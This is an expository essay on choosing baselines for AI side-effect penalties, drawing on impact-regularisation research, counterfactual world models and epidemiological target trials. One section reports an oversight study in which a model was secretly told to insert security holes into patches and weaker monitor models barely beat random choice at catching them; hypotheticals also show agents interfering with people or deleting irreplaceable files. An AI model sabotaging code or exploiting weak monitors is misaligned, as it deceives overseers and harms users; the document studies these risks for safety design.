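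An agent that learns about the no-op from experience has the same problem in any state where it has never taken the no-op. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues assumed that nothing would change in such states and got results similar to those with an exact model of the no-op, probably because the agents seldom needed the assumption for long. The agents started training by choosing at random among five actions. At that rate, the chance that the no-op is still untried after 20 visits to a state is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

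The assumption fails wherever something moves without the agent. In the Sushi environment, it would imply that the dish stays where it is, when the belt would actually carry it towards the diner. If the agent assumed this at every point along the belt, the inaction baseline would in effect become the starting state again. The diner in the baseline would never eat, so the agent would again have a reason to keep the food away from the real diner.

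The no-ops an agent has never tried are also likely to be harmful. Doctors treat every critical patient because withholding treatment looks dangerous, and a driving agent has the same reason never to let go of the wheel. If we assumed that nothing would change when the agent does nothing, we would wrongly predict that the car stays on the road.

The stepwise baseline requires the no-op's outcome only in states that the agent visits anyway, at least without rollouts. The inaction baseline requires it in every state that an idle agent would pass through, including states that a busy agent may never visit. In a small gridworld, the agent can wander off to see those states and come back. But in the office that reorganized around an agent for a year, the agent couldn't learn what the office would have been like without it by being idle now. Random exploration also rarely produces long stretches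 of inaction. An agent choosing uniformly at random among five actions, including the no-op, would start with ten no-ops in a row about once in ten million runs.

### Why every action looks large

In a chaotic environment, tiny differences grow until the world with the agent's action is very different from the world without it. Lindner and colleagues argue that this gives the agent an incentive to do nothing, because almost any action incurs a large penalty. Lowering the penalty's weight, β, lets the agent act again, but may also let it cause real damage.

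The robot earns 10 for the route through the vase and 9 for the detour, and breaking the vase counts as a deviation of 1. Suppose that any movement also changes the weather a month later, and that this counts as a deviation of 100. The route through the vase is now worth 10 − 101β, the detour 9 − 100β and standing still 0. The detour beats the route through the vase only if β is above 1 and beats standing still only if β is below 0.09, so the robot never takes it. The robot breaks the vase if β is below about 0.1 and stands still if β is higher.

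This matters less if only unusual actions cause large changes. Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for many tasks, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. A penalty that stops an agent from firing a weapon rarely interferes with its work.

Better prediction makes the inaction incentive stronger. An agent with a crude model of the air doesn't connect its footsteps to next month's storms, but one with a powerful physics engine might. Agents also need good predictions to avoid real side effects, so designers can't solve this by making them worse at prediction. Lindner and colleagues leave the problem to the deviation measure, which would have to count a hurricane but ignore the difference between one ordinary day's weather and another.

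### Comparing probabilities instead of histories

Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing probabilities, which avoids much of this problem because it counts only changes that somebody could have predicted beforehand. A robot's footsteps may determine whether it rains on a particular day next month, but they don't change the probability of rain in any forecast people could make now.

Besides their long list of measurements, Armstrong and Levinstein consider other ways to compare the worlds with and without the AI. One measures how much data from the future an ideal observer would need to tell whether the AI had ever run. If no trace remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little impact, and the same would apply to an AI. Another compares only the general shapes of the two distributions of possible futures, such as their averages and spreads, because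 a powerful AI would probably force the future into a narrow range. They warn that an AI might match the shape and still remake the world to suit its goal.

The result also depends on whose probabilities the penalty uses. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's ignorance helps here. An AI that can't predict an event will give it much the same probability whether or not the AI was switched on. This benefit disappears as the AI gets better at prediction, so Lindner and colleagues' worry about capable agents applies to probabilities too.

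Wainwright and Eckersley put a version of the idea into practice. SafeLife can include spawners, which create new life at random, so inaction can lead to many different states. At the end of an episode, they sample 1,000 further states from the world the agent leaves and 1,000 from a copy in which it never acted. They calculate how often each square contains each type of cell, then measure how far the cells in one world would have to move to match the other. Moving a cell by one square counts as about 0.2, while moving it across the board counts as nearly 1, the same as creating a new one.

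This method treats successive moments in one history as separate possibilities. That is reasonable in SafeLife, where patterns either settle down or keep regrowing quickly, but it would fail in an office where losing one contract changes everything that follows. Sampling also adds error. Even if the agent does nothing in a world with spawners, the two samples differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. This error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 1% would take 100,000 states from each world.

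### Tomorrow's weather

Suppose tomorrow's weather is a fair coin flip between rain and sun, and the agent can't affect it. If the designer independently simulates the world with the agent's action and the world with the no-op, the weather differs half the time. If the designer compares probabilities instead, the chance of rain is 0.5 in both worlds. If both simulations use the same coin flip, the weather is always the same in both.

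In the next example, the agent has a machine that can change the weather. The table shows the average penalty if different weather counts as a deviation of 1. For the comparison of probabilities, it shows the change in the probability of rain.

| What the agent does to the weather | Independent coin flips | Comparing probabilities | Same coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses it | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
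| Always makes it rain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Independent simulation is useless here because the penalty is 0.5 whatever the agent does. If the designer sets the penalty for the no-op to zero, every other action still gets a penalty of 0.5, which gives the agent another incentive to do nothing.

We can detect the agent that always makes it rain by comparing probabilities, but not the one that reverses the weather. That agent would ruin every picnic that would have been sunny and save every picnic that would have been rainy, without changing the forecast.

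Using the same coin flip detects both agents but doesn't separate deliberate changes from accidental ones. If an agent's footsteps happen to turn a dry day wet, the designer finds a deviation of 1, even though nobody could have predicted or used the change. In the close election, the same method would count the result as an effect of the AI's breakfast, which Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to avoid.

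### Average effects and individual harm

Comparing probabilities measures an action's effect on a distribution, while using the same coin flip measures what the action changed on one occasion. The same distinction arises in medicine. In Richens and colleagues' example, the gentle and risky treatments both raise survival from 50% to 80%. They prove that such a gain always equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm, which is 0.3 − 0 for the gentle treatment and 0.4 − 0.1 for the risky one. When the agent reverses the weather, the harm and benefit to someone who likes sun cancel out completely.

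Researchers disagree about whether doctors should act on this information. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) argues that if the outcome is death, choosing treatments by individual harm will generally lead to more deaths than choosing them by their overall results. Suppose the risky treatment saved 82% of patients instead of 80%. An agent with a strong enough aversion to harm would still choose the gentle treatment, and two more patients in every hundred would die. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) shows that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings, so the choice between them matters mainly in contested cases.

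The designer of a side-effect penalty faces a similar choice. An agent penalized only for changing probabilities can break one person's window and save another's without penalty, as long as each window's chance of breaking stays the same. An agent penalized for each individual change may refuse to break one window and save another, even when doing so would leave fewer windows broken.

Individual effects are also harder to estimate when the outcome is more complicated than life or death. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) says that researchers then often can't tell whether a treatment does more good than harm without untestable assumptions. The state of a room has far more possible values than a patient's survival.

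### The limits of the 2020 proof

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) proved that their baseline removes interference incentives, but they proved this only for deterministic environments. The proof relies on an agent that follows the default policy reaching exactly the same state as the imaginary reference agent. When chance is involved, the two can reach different states.

In the earlier example, a person in the room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. Suppose the only possible future task requires an intact vase, and there is no discounting. The agent gets an extra reward of 1 if the vase survives both in its own world and in the reference agent's. If the agent does nothing and the two worlds are independent, it gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on average. If it blocks the person, its own vase always survives and its average reward rises to 0.9, so it again has an incentive to interfere.

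If both worlds share the same chance events, the agent earns 0.9 whether or not it blocks the person, so it has no reason to interfere. Once the designer fixes the chance events, each run is deterministic and the proof applies to it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest defining interference this way but leave the general stochastic case to future work, and no one appears to have proved it since.

*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024) uses fixed random seeds to compare simulated agents with and without an intervention. But reusing a seed doesn't always reproduce the same chance events. If a simulator takes all its random numbers from one sequence, an action that uses an extra number shifts all the later ones, so the simulated weather may change even if the action has no physical effect on it. The designer can prevent this by giving each chance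 event its own random number.

### Learned models of inaction

Outside a simulator, an agent can use a world model, which learns from past experience to predict the results of each action. Tong and colleagues compare learned Q-values, which average over chance events such as the weather. Differences in the weather therefore cancel out, but the comparison would also miss an action that reversed the weather.

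*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained on ordinary records can't by itself determine what would have happened on a particular occasion, however large the model or dataset. For example, if it rains on half of all days, it will still rain on half of them whether a machine reverses each day's weather or does nothing. Nobody can observe the same day with and without the machine, so we can't use the records to tell which kind of machine it is.

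The paper's solution is to make an assumption about physics. If the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces, then over a short time they hardly affect each other's influence. The estimated outcome of another action is then

observed outcome + predicted outcome of the other action − predicted outcome of the actual action

For example, suppose a boat's motor normally moves it 10 meters and the current is zero on average. Today the boat moves 13 meters. With the no-op as the other action, the estimate is 13 + 0 − 10 = 3, so the boat would have drifted 3 meters with the motor off. An ordinary world model would predict 0, and a penalty based on that prediction would wrongly count the current's 3 meters as an effect of the motor.

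With this correction, the models explained 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes in four simulated environments, up from 38–46%. The correction also helped them find, in hindsight, an action that would have reached a goal. They succeeded in 35–69% of cases, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the exact simulator but not the observed outcome.

For some penalties, though, the correction makes no difference. If the deviation is the distance between the boat's actual position and its estimated position without the motor, it is 13 − 3 = 10, the same as the difference between the model's two average predictions. The observed outcome matters when the penalty depends on something like whether the boat would have hit a buoy.

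The correction can also go wrong when the disturbance changes the strength of the action. Suppose there is no current, but a worn motor moves the boat only 8 meters. The estimate is then 8 + 0 − 10 = −2, which wrongly implies that the boat would have drifted backwards with the motor off. Sudden contacts also cause errors, which is a problem because they cause many side effects, such as a broken vase. The error is small only over short periods, so the method suits a single skipped action better than a year of inaction. The method also requires positivity, so the records must include the no-op in similar situations.

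*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) argues that it can be easier to predict how an observed history would have changed than to predict a new history from scratch. It imagines a planet whose three suns move chaotically, bringing deadly heat and cold. Someone who took shelter too late can work out whether going a day earlier would have helped without predicting the suns' motion, because they have already seen how the suns moved. The paper's models, which predict such changes, are easier to learn than ordinary world models when the environment is harder to predict than the effects of actions.

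One method trains a model on pairs of outcomes that share the same chance events, which usually requires a simulator. The other starts from an ordinary world model, works out what random input would have produced the observed outcome, and reuses that input with a different action. This can work even if the model is wrong about how often chance events occur. For example, a model that puts the chance of rain at 80% when it is really 50% can still correctly predict that a rainy day would have been rainy if the agent had acted differently.

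However, several causal models may fit the same records, and the method may find the wrong one. This doesn't bias Kim and colleagues' training method, which uses the alternative outcomes only to reduce the noise in its estimate of how to improve the policy. But a side-effect penalty can depend entirely on which causal model is used. If one model has the machine leaving the weather alone and another has it reversing the weather, the penalty is 0 under one and 1 under the other, so the designer has to find out how the machine works.

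## Writing down a default course of action

A designer who can predict the results of any default still has to choose one. Krakovna and colleagues want the baseline to be whatever happens by default, even if that is a crash on the winding road, while Lindner and colleagues want it to be a safe policy. Neither paper gives a method for choosing. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a safe policy by hand, but warn that this takes a long time and isn't always feasible.

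### What the agent caused and how well it did

Suppose a robot is vacuuming a hallway while a tap left running floods the bathroom. The robot ignores the tap and scratches the floor. The flood does 10 units of damage and the scratch does 1. The robot's penalty is 1 if the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, because that baseline includes the flood. The penalty is 11 if the baseline is what would have happened with a careful caretaker in the robot's place, because that baseline includes no damage.

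The penalty of 1 measures what the robot caused, and the penalty of 11 measures how far it fell short of a caretaker. Both figures are correct, so the two papers don't really contradict each other. Problems arise when a designer uses the baseline for one of these measurements to make the other.

With the caretaker as the baseline, the robot has a reason to turn off the tap, which seems harmless. But the baseline depends on a model of the caretaker, and if the modelled caretaker turns off every running tap, the robot also has a reason to stop people from filling their baths. With the default baseline, a robot that the owner bought to watch for leaks could let the flood continue all night without a penalty. Whether the flood should count depends on the robot's job, but Krakovna and colleagues intend the default baseline to be the same for every task. A safe baseline needs rewriting for each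 new job, because caretakers, drivers and nurses do different things to keep people safe.

### The target trial

Before epidemiologists analyze records of what patients did, they settle what they are comparing by writing a protocol for the randomized trial they would like to have run, called the target trial. *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* lists the parts of the protocol: the eligibility criteria, the treatment strategies, the method of assigning people to them, the start and end of follow-up, the outcomes, the causal contrast and the statistical analysis. *Improving the design of observational studies in orthopaedics* (2026) points out that the statistical analysis is only a way of estimating the answer to the question the other parts define. The trial doesn't have to be feasible, according to *Target Trial Emulation*, a guide for bowel disease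 researchers. Researchers can therefore specify exactly a trial that no ethics board would approve.

Early observational studies of hormone therapy after menopause seemed to disagree with later randomized trials about its harms. Didelez (2025), in *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology*, reports that researchers used this routine to resolve the apparent conflict, following the design of a trial when they analyzed the observational data.

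Researchers running a trial almost automatically get its starting point right. They check who is eligible, assign the treatments and then immediately begin to count outcomes. Records have no such moment, and Didelez warns that analysts who let these steps happen at different times can introduce considerable bias. "Former smoker" is a bad treatment for this reason. Researchers couldn't assign people to be former smokers, because those people would need to have smoked and quit before the trial began. They could instead enroll current smokers and assign some of them to quit.

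The same distinction separates two of the baselines for AI agents. The stepwise baseline treats the agent's past actions as an eligibility criterion, so it measures what one more action changes in a world where the agent has already taken them. The inaction baseline treats those past actions as part of the treatment. A designer writing a protocol would have to say which is meant, because the same past actions can't be both.

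The protocol also has to name the alternative to treatment. Didelez gives the example of comparing a bedtime routine that makes children sleep 10% longer than they do now with no intervention, or the "natural course", in which families carry on as they are. This is close to what Krakovna and colleagues want from a baseline. But Didelez notes that a group without treatment can be impractical or irrelevant when patients are so ill that doctors always treat them. Researchers can then compare two treatments, or a new treatment with usual practice. *Evaluating the effectiveness and safety of Xiyanping injection for severe pneumonia*, for example, compares standard care plus the injection, started within 48 hours, with standard care alone.

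Usual practice is a useful baseline for AI because there are records of how it turns out, whereas there may be none for a car without a driver or a ward without nurses. But usual practice can include bad habits, and it changes. Once an agent has done a job for a year, what the agent does is the usual practice, so the agent would be compared with itself. The designer therefore has to base usual practice on a fixed period, such as the month before the agent arrived.

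Some epidemiologists object that target trials limit the questions researchers can ask. Didelez mentions this criticism and replies that a protocol can include treatments that don't exist yet. One group studying why people with cancer seem less likely to develop dementia proposed a trial of an imaginary drug that raises the level of a protein in the brain. The imaginary drug makes the question clearer, but the group could not answer it because their data didn't include measurements of the protein.

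### At least 30 minutes of exercise

Even a written strategy can allow several versions. VanderWeele and Hernan discuss a 2008 study by Taubman and colleagues, which estimated how much heart disease there would be if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. People who already exercise that much can carry on, but everyone else could follow the strategy by doing 30 minutes, 45 or 90.

Taubman and colleagues considered two ways to complete it. In a threshold intervention, anyone below 30 minutes moves up to exactly 30. In a representative intervention, anyone below 30 moves up to the amount done by a randomly chosen similar person who already does at least 30.

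Suppose five otherwise similar people exercise for 0, 10, 20, 40 and 60 minutes a day, an average of 26. Under the threshold intervention, they exercise for 30, 30, 30, 40 and 60 minutes, and the average rises to 38. Under the representative intervention, the three least active people each exercise for either 40 or 60 minutes, so the expected average is 50. If exercise prevents heart disease, the representative intervention will probably look more effective, although both satisfy the same instruction.

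Neither intervention necessarily predicts what people would do if someone told them to exercise more. Those who don't exercise now might choose to do less than similar people who started without being told. Researchers can estimate the effect of the amounts people would choose, but only with the extra adjustment that the warehouse records needed.

A designer can borrow both interventions. If the default is that "a technician frees at least 40 gigabytes of disk space", the technician stops at exactly 40 under the threshold intervention. The representative intervention instead draws the amount from records of what technicians did on similar occasions, including times they deleted 200 gigabytes, far more than needed.

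### A server that runs out of space

Here is how a protocol might work for an agent that frees disk space. A company's server makes a backup at 2:00 every night and needs 40 gigabytes of free space to do so. A script used to run at 22:00 and delete temporary files more than 30 days old, but the company turned it off when it installed the agent. Tonight only 10 gigabytes are free. The temporary folder contains the only copy of an analyst's results from months of work.

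Every default needs the same start time, outcomes and horizon, just as every group in a trial does.

- **Start time:** 22:00 tonight, when the agent would receive the task. If the clock started with the first deletion, the protocol would miss anything the agent broke while it was looking around.
- **Outcomes:** whether the backup succeeds, and which files are gone for good.
- **Horizon:** one month, because the analyst may not open the folder for weeks.

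The version of the default and other people's responses depend on which default the designer chooses.

| Default | Version | Others' responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process never starts | The launch command fails and the old script stays off | Nobody notices before morning | The backup fails and the results survive |
| The existing nightly script runs | The company turns the script back on, with its 30-day rule | Nobody checks what it deletes | The backup succeeds and the results are gone |
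| The task returns to a person | The technician on call frees exactly 40 gigabytes, following the usual checklist | The analyst answers a message about the folder | The backup succeeds and the results survive |

All three entries under "Others' responses" matter. For example, if a low-space alarm wakes the technician at 1:00, "the process never starts" becomes a delayed version of "the task returns to a person". If other agents share the server, the protocol must also specify whether they keep running.

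The list of outcomes needs as much care as the default. A penalty on the number of gigabytes deleted would push the agent towards deleting small files, so it might delete the analyst's results and keep a useless video cache. In a similar example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for the mass of waste it releases compared with an idle plant. The idle plant is a good baseline, but the agent may still choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen, because the penalty counts mass and ignores toxicity.

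To see how each default changes the agent's incentives, suppose a failed backup counts as 10 units of damage and the loss of the analyst's results as 4. The agent can empty the whole temporary folder, which earns a reward of 10, or sort through it first, which takes longer and earns 8. The backup succeeds either way, but emptying the whole folder destroys the results. The penalty has a weight of 1 and counts only losses. The designer can compare the two worlds item by item or compare their total damage.

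| Default | Damage in the baseline | Penalty for emptying the folder, item by item | Penalty for emptying the folder, totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process never starts | 10 (backup) | 4 | 0 |
| The existing nightly script runs | 4 (results) | 0 | 0 |
| The task returns to a person | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With a penalty of 4, sorting is the better choice, since emptying the folder scores 10 − 4 = 6, which is less than 8. With a penalty of 0, the agent empties the folder. The script is the most exact default, because it is a few lines of code that anyone can read, but it is also the worst. It would have destroyed the results, so the agent can destroy them without penalty. The failed launch works as a default only if the designer compares item by item, because otherwise the failed backup offsets the lost results.

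Returning the task to a person gives the right answer in both cases, and it is practical because the agent can do it. The company could pick one night in ten at random, hand the job to the technician and record what happens. That would be a real trial, and the results would keep the model of the technician up to date. Few companies would test "the process never starts" this way, since every test night would put a backup at risk.

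However, this default also gives the agent a duty to act. An agent that left the disk alone would incur a penalty of 10 for the failed backup, because the technician would have prevented the failure. That penalty is reasonable for an agent whose job is to free disk space, but not for one that checks spelling on the same server.

### A baseline action that is safe by assumption

Two papers from 2026 each name a reference point explicitly, and they take different sides on what it is for. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026) needs a safe one. In each state s, somebody designates a baseline action a₀, and a group of overseers, such as smaller language models, gives every available action a score. If U(s, a) is the agent's own score for action a and qᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's, the system picks the action with the highest

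U(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

This has the same form as attainable utility preservation, with the overseers' scores in place of Q-values. After each decision the system observes a loss ℓ, which is 1 if something went wrong and 0 if not, and changes the weight:

new λ = λ + η · (ℓ − α)

Here α is the failure rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the steps. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.3, a failure raises λ by 0.285 and a success lowers it by 0.015. Undoing one failure takes 19 successes, so the system settles at one failure in 20.

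The proof depends on the assumption that the baseline action never causes a loss. If λ gets high enough, the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain, and the system always picks the baseline. Call that level λ̄, and let λ₀ be the starting weight. After n decisions, the average loss is then at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

With λ₀ at 0, λ̄ at 0.9 and η at 0.3, the second term is 4/n, or about 1.3 percentage points after 300 decisions. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

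This method would fail if the default led to harm, as in the crash on the winding road. Suppose the baseline action causes a loss half the time and α is 0.05. Whenever the system picks the baseline, λ rises by 0.45η on average, which makes the system more likely to pick the baseline again, even though the baseline caused the losses. So the method can't use the kind of baseline Krakovna and colleagues have in mind unless the default happens to be safe.

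The main experiment used 300 real software issues. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. The quickest was the baseline. The most thorough had an even chance of containing a security hole that the researchers had secretly told the model to insert. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch with only four random files from the project for context. The last column below, added here for comparison, gives the share of issues a designer could expect to solve by choosing at random between the quickest and the most thorough patch, with the odds set to produce the same share of sabotaged patches.

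| Method | Sabotaged patches | Issues solved | Issues solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% | – |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The system stayed close to its targets, but the overseers' judgment seems to have added little. At the 5% target, the advantage over random choice was about two issues in 300. Unlike the random method, though, the controller can be used without knowing in advance how common sabotage is. When the researchers raised the chance of sabotage from 20% to 80% partway through another test, the failure rate stayed at about 6% with a 5% target.

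A test in text-based adventure games gave a better trade-off. In one game, always choosing the baseline led to no avoidable ethical violations and an average reward of 35.0, while an agent without oversight committed such violations in 21.5% of steps and earned 54.0. With a target of 15%, the violation rate was 12.7% and the average reward was 55.5. The baseline is safe by definition in these games because the loss counts only violations beyond the fewest available, so the least harmful option has a loss of zero even if every option hurts somebody.

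The researchers also tried four rules for choosing the baseline in the software test, such as always taking the quickest patch or the one the overseers scored highest on average. With a target of 10%, sabotage rates ranged from 9.8% to 11.1%. They conclude that the method doesn't need an expert to specify the baseline. That is true of the failure rate, which the controller keeps near the target by adjusting λ, but a poor baseline could reduce the number of issues solved, which the paper doesn't report for each rule. In an earlier version of the test with a 5% target, the system fell back on the baseline in 66% of cases, so much of what users got was the baseline itself. The paper also says the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average.

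### The value of having no agent

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026) measures an agent's performance against a baseline, V∅, which is the total reward people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. Any performance below V∅ is detrimental. Because this includes a robot that breaks one vase, the definition also needs a scale to separate catastrophic harm from minor harm.

The other end of the scale is the orthogonal value, V⊥. This is the expected reward from a future that has nothing to do with what people want, or more exactly from the simplest random sequence of states that is independent of their preferences. Performance V is catastrophic to degree c, a number between 0 and 1, if

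V ≤ c · V⊥ + (1 − c) · V∅

The paper illustrates this with a Minecraft player who has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 types of block. A very short program can pick every block at random, and another can fill the world with air. Both destroy the entire city, which is why the paper treats a fall to V⊥ as catastrophic. The worst possible outcome would be lower still, such as a city of giant spiders for a player terrified of them. To build that, an agent would have to know what the player hates, and the paper is about agents that are indifferent to people rather than malicious.

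In the grid where people keep improving their surroundings until an agent takes over, V∅ is 7.8 and V⊥ is 0. An agent that always stays put has a value of 4.1, so it is catastrophic to a degree of 1 − 4.1/7.8, or about 0.47. A side-effect penalty with "stay" as the no-op would give the same agent a penalty of zero.

The paper compares its baseline with Kosoy's, a similar but not equivalent one in which the agent hands every decision to a human. In the grid, a person who knew the best location and made every choice for the agent could move towards it at every step instead of 80% of them, so always delegating might be worth more than 7.8. In an office it might be worth less, if a person has to answer hundreds of questions a day that nobody used to ask. "The task returns to a person" is ambiguous in the same way, because the technician may take over the whole job or may approve the agent's deletions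 one at a time.

Laidlaw and colleagues' 2024 definition of reward hacking also uses a reference point. An agent hacks a proxy reward if it does better than a reference policy on the proxy but worse on the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* objects that the designer can choose any reference policy. If the policy is excellent, an agent can do worse than it and still help. A safe baseline has the same drawback when a designer uses it to decide whether an agent did damage. The robot in the hallway, for example, fell 11 units short of the caretaker but caused only 1 unit of damage.

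### The doctor who withholds treatment

A default can be exact and easy to predict but still be wrong. Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, so the default action itself never counts as harmful.

Suppose a doctor can offer only the risky treatment from their example, which raises the survival rate from 50% to 80%. The doctor withholds it, and the patient dies. If the default is no treatment, the doctor has done no harm. If the default is to give the treatment, the expected harm of withholding it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the chance that a patient would be cured with it and die without it.

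| Default action | Expected harm of withholding the treatment | Expected harm of giving it |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.1 |
| The risky treatment | 0.4 | 0 |

Suppose an agent makes the decision by maximizing the chance of survival minus λ times the expected harm. With no treatment as the default, giving the treatment scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and withholding it scores 0.5. If λ is above 3, the agent withholds the treatment, and 50 patients in 100 die instead of 20. With treatment as the default, giving it scores 0.8 and withholding it scores 0.5 − 0.4λ, so the agent gives it whatever λ is. Both defaults would count as well defined under any test, and a longer protocol wouldn't help choose between them.

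Richens and colleagues suggest that the default should depend on the question. They would compare a medicine with a placebo to find out whether it harms people, and a doctor's decision with standard clinical practice to find out whether the doctor's negligence did. The second comparison gives the right answer for the doctor who withholds treatment, provided that standard practice is good. If standard practice is to give the risky treatment, a doctor who gives it does no harm by definition, although it kills ten patients in every hundred who would have lived without it. Similarly, if the nightly script is the default, the loss of the analyst's results doesn't count as harm.

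In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern use a default utility instead of a default action. The default utility is a level of well-being that serves as the standard for everyone's actions. Roughly, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome below that level rather than a better one that another action would have brought about. If the level for a patient is survival, a doctor can do harm by withholding a treatment that would have worked or by giving one that kills someone who would have recovered without it. With a single default action, either withholding or treating would be the default, and so would not count as harm.

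Someone still has to set the level. If the level is what an untreated patient could expect, a doctor who withholds treatment has failed to help but has not harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues raise the same difficulty about a fictional law that forbids robots to "allow humanity to come to harm", since it is unclear whether a robot that does nothing causes harm or just fails to do good.

Setting a high standard for a side-effect penalty can again lead the agent to interfere with what people are doing. If the standard is that the sushi stays on its dish, a robot that lets the diner eat it falls short, just like the doctor who lets the patient die, even though nobody has asked the robot to guard the sushi. A protocol for an agent's default should therefore also list what the agent is responsible for.
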